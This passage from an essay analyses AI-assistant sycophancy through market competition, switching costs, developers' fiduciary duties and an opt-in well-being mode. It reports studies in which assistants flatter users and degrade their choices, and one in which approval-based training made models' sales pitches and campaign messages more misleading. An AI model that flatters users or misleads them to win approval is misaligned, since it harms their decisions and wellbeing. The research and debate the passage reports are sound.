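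*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a similar limit among 1,500 people who made decisions such as how to invest or how much to give to strangers. Participants rated a more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them offered more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no clear increase after 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much agreement as users want.

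Competition therefore seems to keep flattery near the level users like, just as competition for votes draws parties toward what voters like. A developer that cut flattery well below that level would risk losing users, but one that increased it would gain little. It is less clear how much the present level harms users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made more moderate choices with the ordinary assistant than with no assistant, and more accurate ones where there was a right answer. Making the assistant more sycophantic nearly eliminated the moderating effect. But these decisions were mostly impersonal. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss their own lives with an assistant for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did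 not spend less time with other people.

A market still has one advantage over an election, in which the 54.6 percent who preferred the sycophantic assistant could impose it on everyone. In a market, the other 45.4 percent could use a different assistant if a developer were willing to offer one, though all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward sycophancy by default.

Training on approval can produce similar faults in commercial and political persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers with sales pitches and simulated voters with campaign messages. Before this training, about 1 to 2 percent of the pitches and 5 to 6 percent of the campaign messages were misleading. Training increased misrepresentation in the pitches by an average of 29 percent and disinformation in the campaign messages by an average of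 25 percent. The customers and voters were language models, but real people also preferred one trained model's pitches, in 56 percent of comparisons.

### Switching costs, concentration and business customers

Some users do leave. ChatGPT's market share fell from over 50 percent in January 2026 to 46.4 percent by the end of May, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported in InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026). Some users had lost trust in OpenAI after it signed an agreement with the US Defense Department, and its ads annoyed others. The agreement and the ads were easier to notice than a slight increase in flattery would be.

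Measured by sessions, the market is far more concentrated. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of sessions across six chatbots in September. The two figures probably differ partly because someone who opens ChatGPT every day and Gemini once a month counts as a user of both, though nearly all her sessions are with ChatGPT. Zou's survey fits this explanation. Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent regularly used different assistants for different tasks.

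Users may stay with an assistant because it remembers years of their conversations. A user who gives up history worth $50 to her for a rival worth $30 a year more would need 20 months to come out ahead. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that such losses help leading companies keep their users, and that a right to take the history elsewhere would weaken the effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will do most of the work of moving, so that only history a user can't export would still hold her back.

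High switching costs protect a bad assistant from its rivals, and they could also protect a candid one. If users can't easily leave, a developer can tell them that a business plan is weak with less risk of losing them, much as a politician with a safe seat can correct voters' mistakes. The developer can also show them more ads, which brings in money directly.

People can leave even the largest AI developer more easily than they can leave a government. A shopper in Cook County could buy soda in the next county, but a worker can't choose another country's pension rules without moving there. Rival parties compete for control of the government, and whichever wins sets the rules for everyone.

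People can't easily switch AI assistants at work if their employer chose the one they use, just as savers can't easily leave a pension fund their employer chose. According to Zou, only 28 percent of people on paid Microsoft Copilot plans had bought the plan themselves, while an employer or school provided it for the rest. Employers have a strong interest in an assistant that writes accurate code, but less interest in one that gives candid advice to an employee who asks about joining a union. A company that wants favorable treatment from a government has to lobby for it, whereas a business that builds its own assistant on a developer's model can write its preferences into the system instructions.

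### Should a developer have a trustee's duties?

A trustee who manages someone else's money is a fiduciary, which means she must put the beneficiary's interests ahead of her own. The law imposes this duty instead of relying on competition alone to discipline her. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers have similar obligations when people use their AI assistants over long periods.

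The argument starts from three facts: developers make decisions that affect users' health, judgment and time, users can't check how those decisions are made, and users come to rely on the assistant over months. These facts don't by themselves make a developer a fiduciary, because an employer also has a great deal of power over employees without being their fiduciary. Lange thinks the decisive step is that the developer designs the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, which invites her to rely on it. In fiduciary law, an implied promise of this kind can be binding even if the contract disclaims it.

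One resulting duty is loyalty. A trustee who puts her client's money into a business she profits from breaks this duty even if the investment does well, because the client can't rely on a judgment that the trustee's own interest may have influenced. Lange applies the same rule to developers. Training an assistant on signals that track how much users benefit creates no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, and using them becomes disloyal if the developer knows they mislead but keeps them because correcting them would reduce use. Training on engagement measures tied to revenue creates a conflict from the start, even if no one is harmed. If a developer can neither remove the conflict nor keep it from influencing decisions about users, it must stop the activity.

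Public choice economists are also suspicious of conflicted judgment, but they usually use that suspicion to predict behavior, and they compare policies by whether the public actually lost. A fiduciary rule doesn't require proof of loss, which is useful when the harm from flattery is slow and hard to measure. But the rule can't be used to determine which of two conflicted companies serves its users better. Applied to politics, it would also make much of ordinary democracy improper, since most elected officials have a personal interest in pleasing voters. Lange allows developers to make a profit as long as they don't put it ahead of users' interests.

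Someone must still decide what those interests are. Lange uses a duty of good faith to limit the developer's power to do so. Suppose a developer announces that it is making an existing assistant challenge people more often because it thinks this is good for them, and it expects to lose business as a result. Lange considers this a breach even if the developer is right, because users never authorized the developer to act on its own view of their good. Lange exempts changes that are required by law or needed to prevent abuse.

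This protects users from a paternalistic developer, but it makes flattery awkward to correct. Lange also holds that a flattering assistant violates a duty of candor, so a developer could be obliged to make an update because the old answers misled people, yet act wrongly if it made the same update to improve their lives. Outsiders would have trouble telling which reason was real, and the developer would have a strong incentive to give the acceptable one. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could help judge when users fail to see their own interests and when they just disagree with the developer. These reviewers would have incentives of their own, especially if they hoped the developer would hire them again.

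### An opt-in mode for well-being

Users could instead choose to be challenged. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to keep the ordinary assistant as the default but offer at least one widely available mode trained for long-term well-being. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but after weeks of them she may still not have faced the truth, a problem that ratings of single answers would never reveal.

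In the proposed mode, developers would train the assistant partly on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress toward their goals. They could ask volunteers about these outcomes days or weeks afterward and use established questionnaires on life satisfaction. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain its objections, and users could overrule it.

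Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism with this freedom, though they admit that labels and defaults can still steer people. The freedom to switch modes also brings back the problem of Norma, who prefers salad in the morning and pizza at noon. A user might choose the coach on Sunday and turn it off on Wednesday, when it criticizes her. If the developer treats Sunday's choice as her real preference, it favors one of her conflicting preferences over the other, but if it goes by Wednesday's, the mode will do little for the people who most need it.

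Later measurements can reveal harms that immediate ratings miss. In the three-week study, people rated conversations with the sycophantic assistant as more helpful, even though they became less satisfied with their social lives. But an assistant can also influence regret. It could reduce a user's regret about leaving her job by persuading her that she was right to leave. A developer that chose the questionnaires, set their weight in training and reported the results could choose flattering measures of its own success, just as a nudge unit can. Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose what each mode is optimized for, which would let outsiders check the choice of goals, though it wouldn't ensure that the goals were right.

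A developer's incentive to offer such a mode depends on how it earns money. Anderson and colleagues warn that companies that charge by use or try to retain users gain from longer conversations, even when users would be better off with shorter ones. A company saves money when a subscriber sends fewer messages but keeps paying, and loses advertising revenue when a free user sends fewer, so it would have more reason to offer the mode to subscribers than to people who can't afford to pay.

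Perhaps few people would choose the mode. Only 11 percent of the smokers in the Philippine experiment accepted an account that would penalize them for smoking, although a coach that users can switch off is a much smaller commitment. An opt-in mode would meet Lange's demand for authorization, but it would not remove the conflict of interest in the default assistant. People who never changed the setting would still get answers shaped by the old ratings.
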